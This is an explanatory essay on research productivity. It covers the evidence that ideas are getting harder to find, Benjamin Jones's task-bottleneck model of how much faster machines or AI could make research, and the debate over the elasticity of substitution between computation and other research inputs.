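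Crop yields can understate what agricultural research produces, because weeds and pests evolve resistance and some research only prevents yields from falling. If agronomists spend more of their time replacing herbicides that no longer work, they may be producing as many ideas as ever while yields grow no faster. In medicine, the economists measured progress against cancer by deaths among people already diagnosed, but progress against heart disease by deaths in the whole population, so preventing illness counts as progress for heart research but not for cancer research.

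### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea

All these measures combine two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps and reaches a different result. It links Census Bureau records on US firms to patents over more than four decades. It treats patents as a sign of new ideas, and compares them first with research spending and then with the growth of the firms that own them.

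Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms also got more patents from extra spending. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on R&D obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the mid-2010s.

Among listed firms alone, patents per dollar fell, as in older studies. But listed firms own a shrinking share of patents, and innovation has moved away from manufacturing, whose share of breakthroughs fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s. This casts some doubt on the firm-level results of Bloom and colleagues, who used listed firms.

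*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk magazine on the 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's patents per R&D dollar have risen by about half since 1977. The figure varies so much that it may not have risen at all, but it clearly didn't collapse. Breakthrough patents per dollar roughly tripled.

Fort and colleagues find that sales per worker grow faster at firms whose stock of patents grows faster, and that this link has not weakened. The growth that patents do not explain has declined, especially since 2002. They suggest that other influences on growth have worsened, possibly including how much firms benefit from each other's ideas. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets that no longer reward the most productive firms with more customers.

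These findings conflict with the claim that ideas are harder to find, but they conflict less with Bloom and colleagues' numbers. If a firm has 100 patents and its researchers add ten a year, its stock grows by 10 per cent, but when it has 1,000 patents, the same ten add only 1 per cent. If growth depends on the percentage increase in the stock, as Fort and colleagues' regressions assume, researchers who produce as many patents as ever will still produce less growth. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter. A new statistical method or a theory in physics would usually not count.

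*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), another study of Census data, covers manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It finds that extra R&D raised a firm's productivity by more than it used to, but concludes that ideas also become obsolete faster because rivals replace them. Research could therefore be profitable for each company while the industry's progress stays flat, because each new idea displaces one that was still useful.

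### Papers that break with the past

Growth in yields or sales misses most of basic science, so other researchers look at scientific papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) finds that output per author keeps falling when credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors, despite the internet and better software. But the paper suggests that some listed co-authors may have done little of the work, which would make the researchers who did it look less productive than they are.

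The most widely discussed measure is "disruptiveness". A study scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and low if they cite both, which suggests that it consolidated the earlier work. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. One, covering 41 million papers, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, however. This resembles the Moore's Law result, in that a much larger research effort produced important work at a steady rate.

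Critics led by Holst argue that the decline comes from faulty records. A paper with no recorded references can't share citations with earlier work, so it looks extremely disruptive, and such gaps are plausible in old databases. Park and colleagues replied that the critics' own data and regression still show a significant decline, about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. Petersen and colleagues found that, after statistical controls, the trend between 1995 and 2015 was no larger than noise. Wu and colleagues object that most of the decline happened before 1990 and that the study left out papers with few references or very many citations.

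The defenders are mostly judging criticism of their own claim, so their verdict calls for a little caution. Studies that do not use citations give them a better argument. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But researchers have also found declining disruptiveness in Japanese woodblock prints and Brazilian forró music. Perhaps any tradition builds more on itself as it ages, in which case the index may be a poor measure of how fast science advances.

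Some of the exceptions are in fields that use a lot of computation. Disruptiveness rose after 2014 in AI research and after 2010 in economics papers that use machine learning, and highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology. But AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. These fields are also young, which could by itself explain a rise in disruptiveness.

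The 41-fold fall in research productivity that economists report comes from comparing national productivity growth with spending on research, software and films, and does not directly measure scientific discovery. People often cite it alongside the decline in disruptiveness as if the two results confirmed each other. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, lists them together.

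### The decline that remains

The decline in percentage growth per effective researcher withstands the objections best. Keeping chip density, corn yields or US productivity growing at a given rate takes several times as much research as it did around 1970. For chips, the fall in research productivity is probably closer to 4- or 8-fold than 18-fold. For wheat, it is between 2- and 12-fold, depending on which research we count and whether we measure progress in bushels or percentages. The evidence that ideas have become scarcer is much weaker, because patents per dollar have held steady or risen, and the decline in disruptive papers is a change in the mix of papers.

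Percentage growth per effective researcher is also the measure that cheap computation should have raised if it was useful. But, like income per person, it reflects advances only after farmers, manufacturers or doctors have put them to use.

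## How slow research steps limit the gain from a fast one

We can work out how large the gain from computers could have been, even though research productivity figures cannot show how much they helped. Benjamin Jones's model lets us do this for any research machine, whether a computer, a centrifuge or an AI system. As long as the machine is used only for the tasks it already does, the gain depends mainly on the share of the research budget spent on it and on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

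### Tasks, machines and a budget

Jones starts with an outcome that researchers want to improve, such as wheat yields or survival with heart disease, and calls its level Z. Improving it takes many tasks. He treats them as a continuous range from 0 to 1, so that he can speak of a third of the tasks without counting them, and writes r(j) for the amount of task j that a laboratory gets done. The speed of improvement is

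improvement in Z = ζ × Z^φ × R

Here ζ (zeta) is a constant that sets the scale, and φ is idea difficulty. R is the laboratory's total research output, which combines all the tasks in a CES function:

R = [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) determines what kind of average this is. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a laboratory can make up for neglecting one task by doing more of another. With θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and with θ = −1 the harmonic mean, in which small values count for most. As θ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches the smallest r(j), however large the others are. Jones assumes θ is below 0. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5, and θ = 0 to σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case.

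In the model, people can do every task, and one researcher produces H units of any task. This is a simplification, since real researchers are better at some things than others. Machines can do only a share γ (gamma) of the tasks, but at task j a machine produces m(j) units, which may be far more than H. A researcher costs the wage w and a machine costs μ (mu), so a unit of work costs w/H from a person and μ/m(j) from a machine. The laboratory uses a machine only where it is cheaper.

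To make R as large as possible, the laboratory should divide its fixed budget D so that spending on each task is proportional to the task's unit cost raised to the power 1−σ. At σ = 0.5, that is the square root of the unit cost. If one task becomes 100 times cheaper, the laboratory should therefore spend a tenth as much on it, relative to tasks whose cost has not changed, and get ten times as much of it done. Buying 100 times as much would waste money, because the other tasks would limit the results.

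With the budget divided this way, one unit of research output costs

P = [γ × (μ/M)^(1−σ) + (1−γ) × (w/H)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

and total output R is D divided by P. M is an average of the machines' productivities that gives most weight to the tasks they do worst, since machine tasks can hold each other up too.

### What perfect machines are worth

The two terms inside the bracket are in proportion to the laboratory's spending on machines and on people. Let s be the machines' share of that spending. If the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, a unit of their work costs nothing and the first term disappears. The bracket shrinks to 1−s of its old size, and research output rises by a factor of

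(1−s)^(1/(σ−1))

This is a cap, since no further improvement in the same machines can add anything.

Jones's main example assumes that machines take over tasks making up a third of research costs (s = 1/3) and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (σ = 0.5). Even if the machines did those tasks perfectly and for free, research would be only (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times as fast.

At σ = 0.5 the model behaves like a project whose steps follow one another, where doubling the money spent on a step halves the time it takes. Suppose a wheat-breeding laboratory spends $100,000 a year on machines and $200,000 on people, and a project takes 12 months, four on machine steps and eight on human steps. (The shares of time and money match in this way when a laboratory spends its money well.) If the machine steps become instant, the project takes eight months, so the laboratory works 1.5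 times as fast. It can also use the $100,000 it no longer needs for machines to hire 50% more people, which cuts the human steps from eight months to five and a third, another factor of 1.5. Together, the two changes make the laboratory 2.25 times as fast.

The gain from hiring is the less certain part. It depends on extra people speeding up the remaining steps, which is not always possible, since extra agronomists cannot make wheat ripen sooner. It also depends on the laboratory hiring people at the old wage. Jones assumes constant wages because research and development is only about 3 per cent of the economy, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory in the world had money to spare at once, they would compete for the same trained scientists, and for some years much of the money would probably go on higher salaries. The true gain would then be closer to 1.5 than to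 2.25.

### Most of the gain comes early

Machines that are far from perfect can deliver most of this gain. A 1 per cent improvement in the machines raises research output by s per cent at first, and by less as the machines get better and their share of the budget shrinks. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, machines that are ten times better make research 1.68 times as fast, and machines that are 100 times better make it 2.04 times as fast. Even infinitely better machines would make research only about 10 per cent faster than that.

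The exact size of the fall in computing prices therefore hardly matters. Benjamin Jones, in his talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said that calculations per dollar had risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades. That is billions of times larger than the factor of tens of millions implied by the price series of Nordhaus and of Coyle and Hampton. In his model, with these values, the difference would change the speed of research by less than 0.1 per cent.

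By Nordhaus's estimates, the price of computation fell by about 40 per cent a year relative to other prices, so computation became a hundred times cheaper in about nine years. If the model were right and computers had kept to the same tasks, researchers would have had nearly all the benefit within a decade or so, and improvements in computers over the past 40 years would have been worth almost nothing to them. Few climate modellers or geneticists would accept that. The most likely explanation is that computers took on new tasks, since in the model machines can exceed the cap by taking over work that people now do.

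### Whose share counts

A third is too high an estimate of the share of research spending that AI could make free. Jones takes the figure from US and OECD statistics, in which labour accounts for about two thirds of the total, but he points out that much of the rest goes on buildings and materials. He therefore repeats the calculation for a case in which AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, while equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators stays as it is. The share that becomes free is then a sixth, and the cap is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

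For cheap computation, the relevant share is the share laboratories spent on calculation before it became cheap. If that share was 5 per cent, the gain is capped at a factor of 1.11. If it was 1 per cent, the cap is 1.02, which is too small to detect in the records of any field.

A factor of 1.44 would still be a large gain if it lasted. Jones notes that raising productivity growth by about that factor, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, would make people some 50 times richer after 150 years. At 1.8 per cent they would be about 15 times richer.

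But a one-off improvement in machines would not keep growth at 2.6 per cent for that long. All the multiples above are immediate gains at the present level of Z, and Jones says the long-run effect on growth is smaller if φ is below 1, as Bloom and colleagues found it to be for both chips and the whole economy. If other research effort continues as before, growth drifts back to its old rate, and Z remains permanently higher than it would have been. Making research 2.25 times as effective would eventually raise the whole economy's productivity by less than a third, but it would add almost six doublings of chip density, because progress lowers research productivity much more steeply in the whole economy than in chips. So the effect of a faster research machine depends at least as much on φ as on bottlenecks.

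### How the cap depends on σ

The table shows the increase in research speed for different values of σ, calculated from Jones's formulas.

| σ | θ | Perfect machines, a third of the budget | Machines a million times better, a third of the budget | Perfect machines, 5% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Minus infinity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.11 |
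| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 58 | 18 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | 100 | No limit |

When σ is close to 0, the laboratory needs its tasks in nearly fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame. Better machines then help only by saving money that the laboratory can spend on more of every task. If σ is 1, the gain has no cap, and if σ is above 1, perfect machines can replace the other tasks.

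The cap on the speedup rises steeply as σ goes from 0.8 to 1. Someone who thinks research tasks are complements with σ = 0.9 agrees with Jones that bottlenecks exist, but would expect perfect machines to speed up research 58-fold, while Jones expects a 2.25-fold speedup. The bottleneck argument needs σ to be well below 1, and showing that every task is necessary isn't enough.

In the last column, where a machine accounts for 5 per cent of the budget, even σ = 0.9 limits the gain to a factor of 1.67. At σ = 1, where there is no bottleneck in this sense, a millionfold improvement would only double the speed of research. So Jones's test of checking whether progress exploded after one research step improved vastly works only for steps that once took up a large part of the budget.

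### Amdahl's Law

Computer scientists worked with the same idea before economists applied it to research. If a program spends some fraction p of its running time on work that a new processor does k times as fast, Amdahl's Law gives the speed-up as

1 / ((1−p) + p/k)

If a fraction p of the work is done k times as fast, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1−p), however large k gets. A program that spends a tenth of its time on steps that extra processors can't speed up will never run more than ten times as fast, however many are added. Similarly, an agronomist who spent one month in eight on arithmetic worked only 14 per cent faster with a computer, because the other seven months of work took as long as before.

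Jones points out that Amdahl's law is a harmonic average of the speeds of a program's parts, weighted by each part's share of the running time, so θ = −1 and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5. His cap on the gain in research is higher because money saved on the fast step can be spent on hiring. A program has no budget to reallocate, so it gains only the time saved. If p, the share of running time that can be sped up, is a third, the program can run at most 1.5 times as fast, without the second factor of 1.5 that comes from hiring.

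Jones leaves out the second factor when he explains the idea to a general audience. In his San Francisco talk, he imagined half of the tasks in cancer research becoming infinitely productive while the other half stayed at 1, and said that the harmonic average of one and infinity is two. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," he concluded. But if the infinitely productive tasks had also taken half of the budget, and the laboratory could move that money to the other tasks, his model would give four. The gain is still finite, but the difference between two and four matters when the dispute is about whether AI will double the speed of research or multiply it by ten.

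Amdahl's Law also assumes that the program stays the same. People who get faster computers often run bigger programs instead of finishing the old ones sooner, just as the agronomist might plant hundreds of small plots if the arithmetic took no time. The law correctly gives the time saved on the old job but doesn't measure the value of the new one.

### The evidence for σ = 0.5

Jones relies most on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They used a research production function like the one above to estimate θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how results varied with the inputs. They found that θ was below 0 in every field, with a median of about −1, or σ = 0.5. This is the only direct estimate for research that Jones cites, and its consistency across fields is impressive.

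However, the estimate measures how much a strong researcher can make up for a weak one on the same team, and Jones uses it for how much a fast computer can make up for a slow experiment. He acknowledges in a footnote that the study did not vary machines, but says that the same analytic principles apply. They may, since people on a team often do different tasks. But a team can also do badly because its weakest member made a mistake that ruined the paper, or because good researchers put less effort into projects with weaker colleagues, and neither would be much evidence about computers. The people on research teams also differ far less than a computer and a pencil do, so applying the estimate to a millionfold change in one input is a large extrapolation.

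Jones's other arguments for a low σ are conceptual. One is that many projects fail if a single part fails. A rocket without an engine doesn't fly, and an answer that is 98 per cent right gets a good mark in an exam but may make a real project fail. This is persuasive evidence that each part is essential, but, as Jones's paper makes clear, it shows only that σ is at most 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ equals 1, a missing part also reduces output to zero, yet improving the other parts can raise output without limit.

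His example of the regression that would take a lifetime by hand is also weaker than it looks. In the model every task is essential. If that were true, economists before computers would have spent nearly all their money on inverting enormous matrices. Instead, they ran small regressions or used other methods. Large regressions partly replaced that earlier work, so the gain to economics was the advantage of a large regression over a small one, which is less than the time saved suggests.

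Jones and Tonetti base their lower value of 0.3, for the economy as a whole, on estimates of how easily firms can replace workers with capital. A review of such estimates by Gechert and colleagues argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies found 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because a firm that replaces workers with machines can also change which tasks the machines do. That reasoning is sound within their model, but the estimates come from the production of ordinary goods and services. Research might be less flexible, since experiments must be run before they can be analysed, or more flexible, since researchers can choose which questions to ask. On present evidence, 0.5 is a fair central guess for research, but 0.8 would be hard to rule out in a particular field.

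### From one field to the whole economy

Jones adds a further bottleneck between research and living standards. Each field of research improves its own Z, such as the efficiency of solar cells or the yield of wheat, and the economy combines these improvements. If people can't easily replace one kind of good with another, the slowest fields limit the overall gain. He calls this the "double bottleneck".

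The economist William Baumol described this mechanism in 1967. When productivity in an industry rises quickly, its prices fall, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it even though they buy more. Spending shifts towards whatever is hard to improve. Jones illustrates this with restaurants, which work much as they did 50 years ago. Americans spend far more on eating out than on computers, so another large improvement in computers raises average productivity less than it once did.

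Suppose that productivity grows by 2 per cent a year in every industry, and then AI makes research ten times as fast in fields that serve half of the economy. Productivity growth rises to 20 per cent in that half and 11 per cent in the economy as a whole. But the fast half's products get cheaper every year and take up a shrinking share of spending. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves is 0.5, growth in the whole economy falls to about 4.5 per cent after 20 years and 2.5 per cent after 40, even though research in the faster fields is still running at ten times its old speed.

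Health is similar because a person depends on many organs. Curing every cancer would add only a limited number of years to people's lives, since they would then die from other causes such as heart disease or dementia. Extending life a lot would require progress against most of the major diseases at about the same time.

This second bottleneck matters more for AI if AI helps some fields much more than others. In the discussion after his talk, Jones said AI might do well in services, such as medical diagnosis and legal work, which make up much of the modern economy and have been hard to improve. If it does, the slow half in the example above would also speed up, and the loss would be smaller.

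### Infinite software

Charles Jones makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. With weak links, he says, an infinite amount of one task raises GDP only by that task's share of GDP. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinite software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer.

The rule is an approximation. With σ = 0.3, the cap formula gives about 3 per cent if the economy can move the freed resources to other uses, and a little under 1 per cent if it can't. Both figures are small because software's share is small.

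The same arithmetic fits poorly with another example in his slides, that making 17 of the 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links cost the same, those 17 account for 85 per cent of the cost, and the formula with σ = 0.3 gives a 15-fold gain when resources can move between links and about a 2.25-fold gain when they cannot. Weak links keep the gain modest only if the strengthened links were a small part of the cost, or if nobody can shift money and people to the remaining links.

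The software example also covers only what software does now. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of an online talk by Charles Jones and Tonetti, specifies infinite productivity in "current software tasks". Software that wrote legal contracts or planned experiments would take over tasks from other parts of the economy, so software's share of GDP today is a poor guide to what that would be worth. The 2 per cent is a single jump in income and leaves out any faster research that free software might bring, which would raise income again each year for as long as it lasted.

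## Telling bottlenecks from other explanations of flat progress

Nobody has directly measured how easily computation replaces other inputs to research. Economists who think it is a poor substitute rely heavily on the historical record. But the usual measures of that record would have looked the same if substitution had been easy, so they don't support this view.

### Two histories with the same record

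A hypothetical research field improves its target, such as crop yield, by the same percentage every year for fifty years. Over that period, its effective number of researchers grows 18-fold, as it did in semiconductors, and computation becomes 100 million times cheaper relative to wages. The field spends 5 per cent of its budget on computation at the start.

In one version of this history, σ is 0.5. The field spends less and less on computation as the price falls, and by the cap formula cheap computation multiplies total research input by only about 1.1. With 18 times the researchers, total input is about 20 times what it was at the start. Progress is no faster than before, so each unit of input yields about a twentieth of what it did then, which means ideas have become about 20 times harder to find.

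In the other version σ is 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, and the field keeps spending 5 per cent of its budget on computation however cheap it gets. Every tenfold fall in the price multiplies research input by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, so a fall by a factor of 100 million, which is eight tenfold falls, multiplies it by about 2.5. Total input has then grown about 45 times, and ideas have become 45 times harder to find.

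An economist who divides growth by effective researchers gets the same 18-fold fall in research productivity whether computers added a tenth to a field's research or more than doubled it.

The starting share of 5 per cent matters as much as σ. If it had been 1 per cent, the Cobb–Douglas gain over half a century would have been a factor of only 1.2, even though the field would have no bottleneck.

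With a starting share of 20 per cent, the gain is a factor of about 1.6 if σ is 0.5 and about 40 if σ is 1. If σ is 1, progress could have stayed steady only if ideas had become more than 700 times harder to find, which is hard to believe. Flat progress is therefore decent evidence of complementarity in fields that used to spend heavily on calculation, but almost none in fields that didn't. Benjamin Jones doesn't give the starting share for his example of the large regression, but it was probably small.

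### What spending on computers can reveal

The two histories differ in computing's share of the budget, which falls from 5 per cent to about 0.0005 per cent in the first and stays at 5 per cent in the second. As long as computers are used for the same tasks, an n-fold fall in their price multiplies spending on them, relative to all other spending, by n^(σ−1). A 100-fold fall therefore cuts relative spending to a tenth of its earlier level if σ is 0.5, a twenty-fifth if it is 0.3, and about 63 per cent if it is 0.9.

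A century of laboratory accounts would therefore be very useful, but no long series of this kind seems to exist. Even a laboratory's own books can be misleading, because governments often buy supercomputers centrally and give out time on them for free.

The nearest substitute is Jones and Tonetti's series for US private business, in which computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0. They take the fall as a sign that σ is below 1. They say so more directly in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), the January slides that preceded their March draft, where the chart is captioned "σ < 1".

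The change since 2000 agrees with them in direction, but not in size if computers kept to the tasks they were doing in 2000. By Hampton's more cautious estimate, computation became about 100 times cheaper between 2000 and 2022. The share should then have dropped from 4.3 per cent to about 0.45 per cent with σ at 0.5, or to below 0.2 per cent at the 0.3 that the March draft assumes, but it dropped only to 3.0 per cent.

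The price may have fallen less than 100-fold, because businesses buy whole machines as well as raw computation. If it fell only tenfold, the share should still have dropped to 1.4 per cent at σ = 0.5, less than half its earlier level.

If computers took on no new tasks, the actual fall in their share implies a σ of about 0.92 for the 100-fold price fall and 0.84 for the tenfold one. Both values are below 1, as the caption says, but they would ruin the argument it supports. With σ at 0.92, perfect machines that start with a third of a research budget would speed research up about 160 times, compared with 2.25 times at Jones's preferred 0.5. The late 1990s fit the fixed-task reading even less well. Computers were quickly getting cheaper while their share rose, which would require σ above 1 on these assumptions.

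### Easy substitution or new tasks

The other possibility is that σ is low and computers kept taking on new tasks. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) built a growth model around this idea, and Jones and Tonetti build on it. Better machines lower the share of income that goes to machines, as cheap arithmetic did in the wheat trial's budget, while automation raises that share by moving the cost of tasks from wages to machines. These two effects can offset each other for a long time, so the economy can grow steadily while machines keep improving and automation is still far from complete.

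For computers since 2000, the second force, computers taking over new tasks, would not have to be very large. Their price fell 100-fold over 22 years, or about 19 per cent a year. At σ = 0.5, the tasks that computers already do then lose about 10 per cent of their share of costs each year, or roughly 0.36 percentage points when the share is 3.6 per cent. The actual share fell by only about 0.06 points a year, so computers would have to take over new tasks worth about 0.3 per cent of all costs each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines of all kinds take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, or about 1 per cent of all costs. Computers would need to account for a little under a third of that, which seems plausible for the decades of the internet, the spreadsheet and the online shop.

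The same chart therefore fits both an economy where σ is about 0.92 and computers keep doing the same tasks, and a very different one where σ is 0.5 and computers take on more tasks every year.

The same ambiguity appears in the imagined research field. Suppose σ is again 0.5, but computers take over just enough new tasks, about 0.8 per cent of the budget each year, to hold their share at 5 per cent. The table compares this third history with the other two.

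| | σ = 0.5, fixed tasks | σ = 1, fixed tasks | σ = 0.5, new tasks each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers | up 18-fold | up 18-fold | up 18-fold |
| Measured research productivity | down 18-fold | down 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Research input gained from cheap computation | 1.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| How much harder ideas became | 20-fold | 45-fold | 45-fold |
| Computing's share of the budget at the end | 0.0005% | 5% | 5% |

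The second and third histories give the same gain because, in any short period, the gain from cheaper computation is computation's share of the budget times the percentage fall in its price, whatever σ is. This depends on Jones and Tonetti's proof that a task adds nothing to productivity at the instant a machine takes it over. A firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the benefit comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting cheaper.

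We could therefore work out how much cheap computation helped from a full record of computing's share of research budgets, without estimating σ. Forecasts would still need a separate estimate of σ, because in the second history machines could keep speeding up research forever while doing the same tasks, while in the third the gains end unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti make the same point about machines in general. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving, capital's share of private business income would have fallen to about zero by 2023. Instead, it rose from 35 to 42 per cent.

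Jones and Tonetti also have a better argument than the chart for preferring low σ with new tasks over high σ without them. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks. If tasks are complements, this raises output per worker, and in their formula a given amount of automation raises it more the closer σ is to 1. At σ = 0.75, the automation they measure would by itself have raised labour productivity by 6.8 per cent a year, but measured labour productivity grew by only about 2.5 per cent a year. For both figures to hold, people's skill at each task and all other sources of productivity would together have had to get worse by at least 4.3 per cent a year since 1950, according to their slides, and that is implausible.

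This rules out a σ of 0.75 only if ChatGPT's estimate of automation is about right. If machines took over tasks at a third of the estimated pace, σ = 0.75 would remain possible. Even the January baseline of σ = 0.5 implied that people and everything else were getting worse by at least 0.9 per cent a year. Halving the rate of automation turned this into a possible improvement of 0.7 per cent. The March draft uses σ = 0.3, at which the figure is −0.1 per cent. The evidence favours fairly strong complements, but a different count of automated tasks could change that conclusion substantially.

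Jones and Liu used industry data to estimate how many tasks machines perform and how good the machines are at them. Jones and Tonetti report that, on those estimates, the quality of machines in manufacturing barely grew after 1960. In Jones and Tonetti's own estimates, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they study. The two models are similar, but Jones and Liu assume that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth, while Jones and Tonetti allow for others but need an outside measure of automation. Because the estimated improvement in machines depends so heavily on assumptions like these, the same kind of data is unlikely to settle the value of σ.

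### What the computer series counts

The income share of computers leaves out government laboratories and most universities, and it covers more than computers. It comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics file on "information processing equipment", a category that in the US national accounts includes telephone networks, medical instruments and photocopiers. The chart's label is just "IT". If the line includes all of this equipment, some of its fall since 2000 may have little to do with computation.

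The series also omits the salaries of people who write programs, since they count as labour. This omission is serious for a laboratory. Suppose our agronomist's arithmetic now costs nothing, but she employs an analyst at $80,000 a year to write the programs that do it. She no longer spends anything on computers, but she may spend more than before on getting calculations done. If we count only her spending on computers, computation looks like a complement that has become nearly free, but once we include the analyst's salary, analysis is still an expensive step that depends on a person.

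The file dates from December 2024, so the series stops before the AI boom of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that spending on AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2024. The equipment's share of income has very likely risen as well, but it is less clear that it has risen enough to reverse the long decline. Private business makes up roughly three quarters of the US economy, so recovering the lost 1.3 percentage points would take about $300 billion a year in extra income for this equipment. If equipment earns about a third of its price each year, firms would have to install about $900 billion more of it than they retire.

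A complete reversal would repeat the pattern of the late 1990s, when the price of computing fell and its share rose. New tasks would be the natural explanation, because AI chips do things that computers did not do in 2000. If the set of tasks were fixed, the same pattern would mean σ is above 1. Either way, the reversal would undermine the simple argument that a falling share shows computing and other inputs are complements. The share also reflects what firms expect to earn, so if they have bought too many chips, it could rise for some years even if computation has not become more useful.

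### Harder ideas

Ideas become much harder to find in all three imagined histories, including the one with the tightest bottleneck. A bottleneck alone can't explain the record, because 18 times as many researchers could have worked on the steps that computers don't do. It is unclear how much of the record is due to ideas becoming harder to find.

Because progress stayed flat, the more someone thinks computers helped research, the harder they must think ideas have become to find. This is a problem for optimists about AI, because the growing difficulty that offset one large boost to research may also offset the next.

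Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while measured research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold. If cheap computation multiplied the industry's research input by 1.1, then research productivity, with computation counted as an input, fell about 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in density. If computation multiplied the input by 2.5, the figure is about 0.26 per cent. This small difference compounds, so a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually add about 16 doublings of density on the first estimate and about 13 on the second. In the whole economy, research productivity falls more than 3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in economic productivity, so the same tenfold increase would only about double economic productivity.

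These calculations assume that a subject's difficulty stays the same whatever tools researchers use. Coey objects to this assumption in the work of Jones and Tonetti, who set φ to −2 based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. He suggests that AI could raise φ by making it easier to find, combine and build on earlier work. He also suggests that researchers might direct their efforts better and waste less of them, so that extra research yields more than the model allows. He admits that the evidence for this is anecdotal so far. His point is reasonable, but people had the same hopes for databases, search engines and electronic journals, and research productivity shows no recovery in the period when those spread, although none of them could read papers as AI can.

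He also doubts that innovation is spread evenly across tasks, as it is in their model. Firms have the strongest reasons to improve the steps that hold them up. A company with fast computers and slow experiments will invest in faster experiments, or in simulations that replace some of them. If this happened often, the record would show computers taking over new tasks, as in the third history, and each bottleneck would be real but temporary.

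Progress may also stay flat without ideas getting harder to find, if the extra researchers go into new products. Economists proposed this explanation in the late 1990s, after Charles Jones had pointed out that research effort kept rising but the economic growth rate did not. If a country has 18 times as many researchers and 18 times as many products to improve, each product gets the same attention as before and improves at the same rate. Research productivity for each product would be constant, even though it would seem to have collapsed when measured for the whole country.

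Bloom and colleagues studied single products largely to test the idea that research has spread across more products. It fails in their cases, because the number of researchers working on transistor density or corn seed rose many times over, though each group was still working on a single product. They also considered the extreme case in which all growth comes from inventing new products. National research productivity is then the right measure, and it fell 41-fold. Spreading out may still explain some of the national fall, since firms develop more kinds of goods than they used to, but it does not explain the case that the two histories are based on.

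### If computation had stayed expensive

The disagreement about computers concerns how fast research would now progress if computation had stayed at its 1970s price, which nobody can observe. If ideas were as hard to find as they are today, progress would run at about 90 per cent of its actual pace in the first imagined history and 40 per cent in the Cobb–Douglas history.

Ideas would not be quite as hard to find, though, because slower progress would have used up fewer of the easy ones. This would make up for part of the lost computation. In the long run, the field would have reached a lower level. For the whole economy, where the ratio is about 3, a 2.5-fold gain in research input would eventually make productivity about 36 per cent higher, and a 1.1-fold gain would make it about 3.5 per cent higher.

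Even the larger figure would be hard to see in the growth record. If the whole 36 per cent arrived within fifty years, it would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, half the average productivity growth of US private business since 1950. But growth has varied by about as much from decade to decade for other reasons, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would be slowing it at the same time. Computers could therefore have contributed a lot to growth even though, as Charles Jones observes, no great invention lifted it above 2 per cent a year.

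The closest thing to an estimate of the counterfactual is Jones and Tonetti's calculation that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87 per cent of productivity growth in private business. Computers did almost nothing in 1950, so in this scenario they still get faster but have few uses. The figure falls to 57 per cent at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5 it rises to 134 per cent, meaning that productivity would have declined without new automation. The loss grows with σ because a higher σ implies faster machine improvement under their method, so an economy that cannot put machines to new uses loses more.

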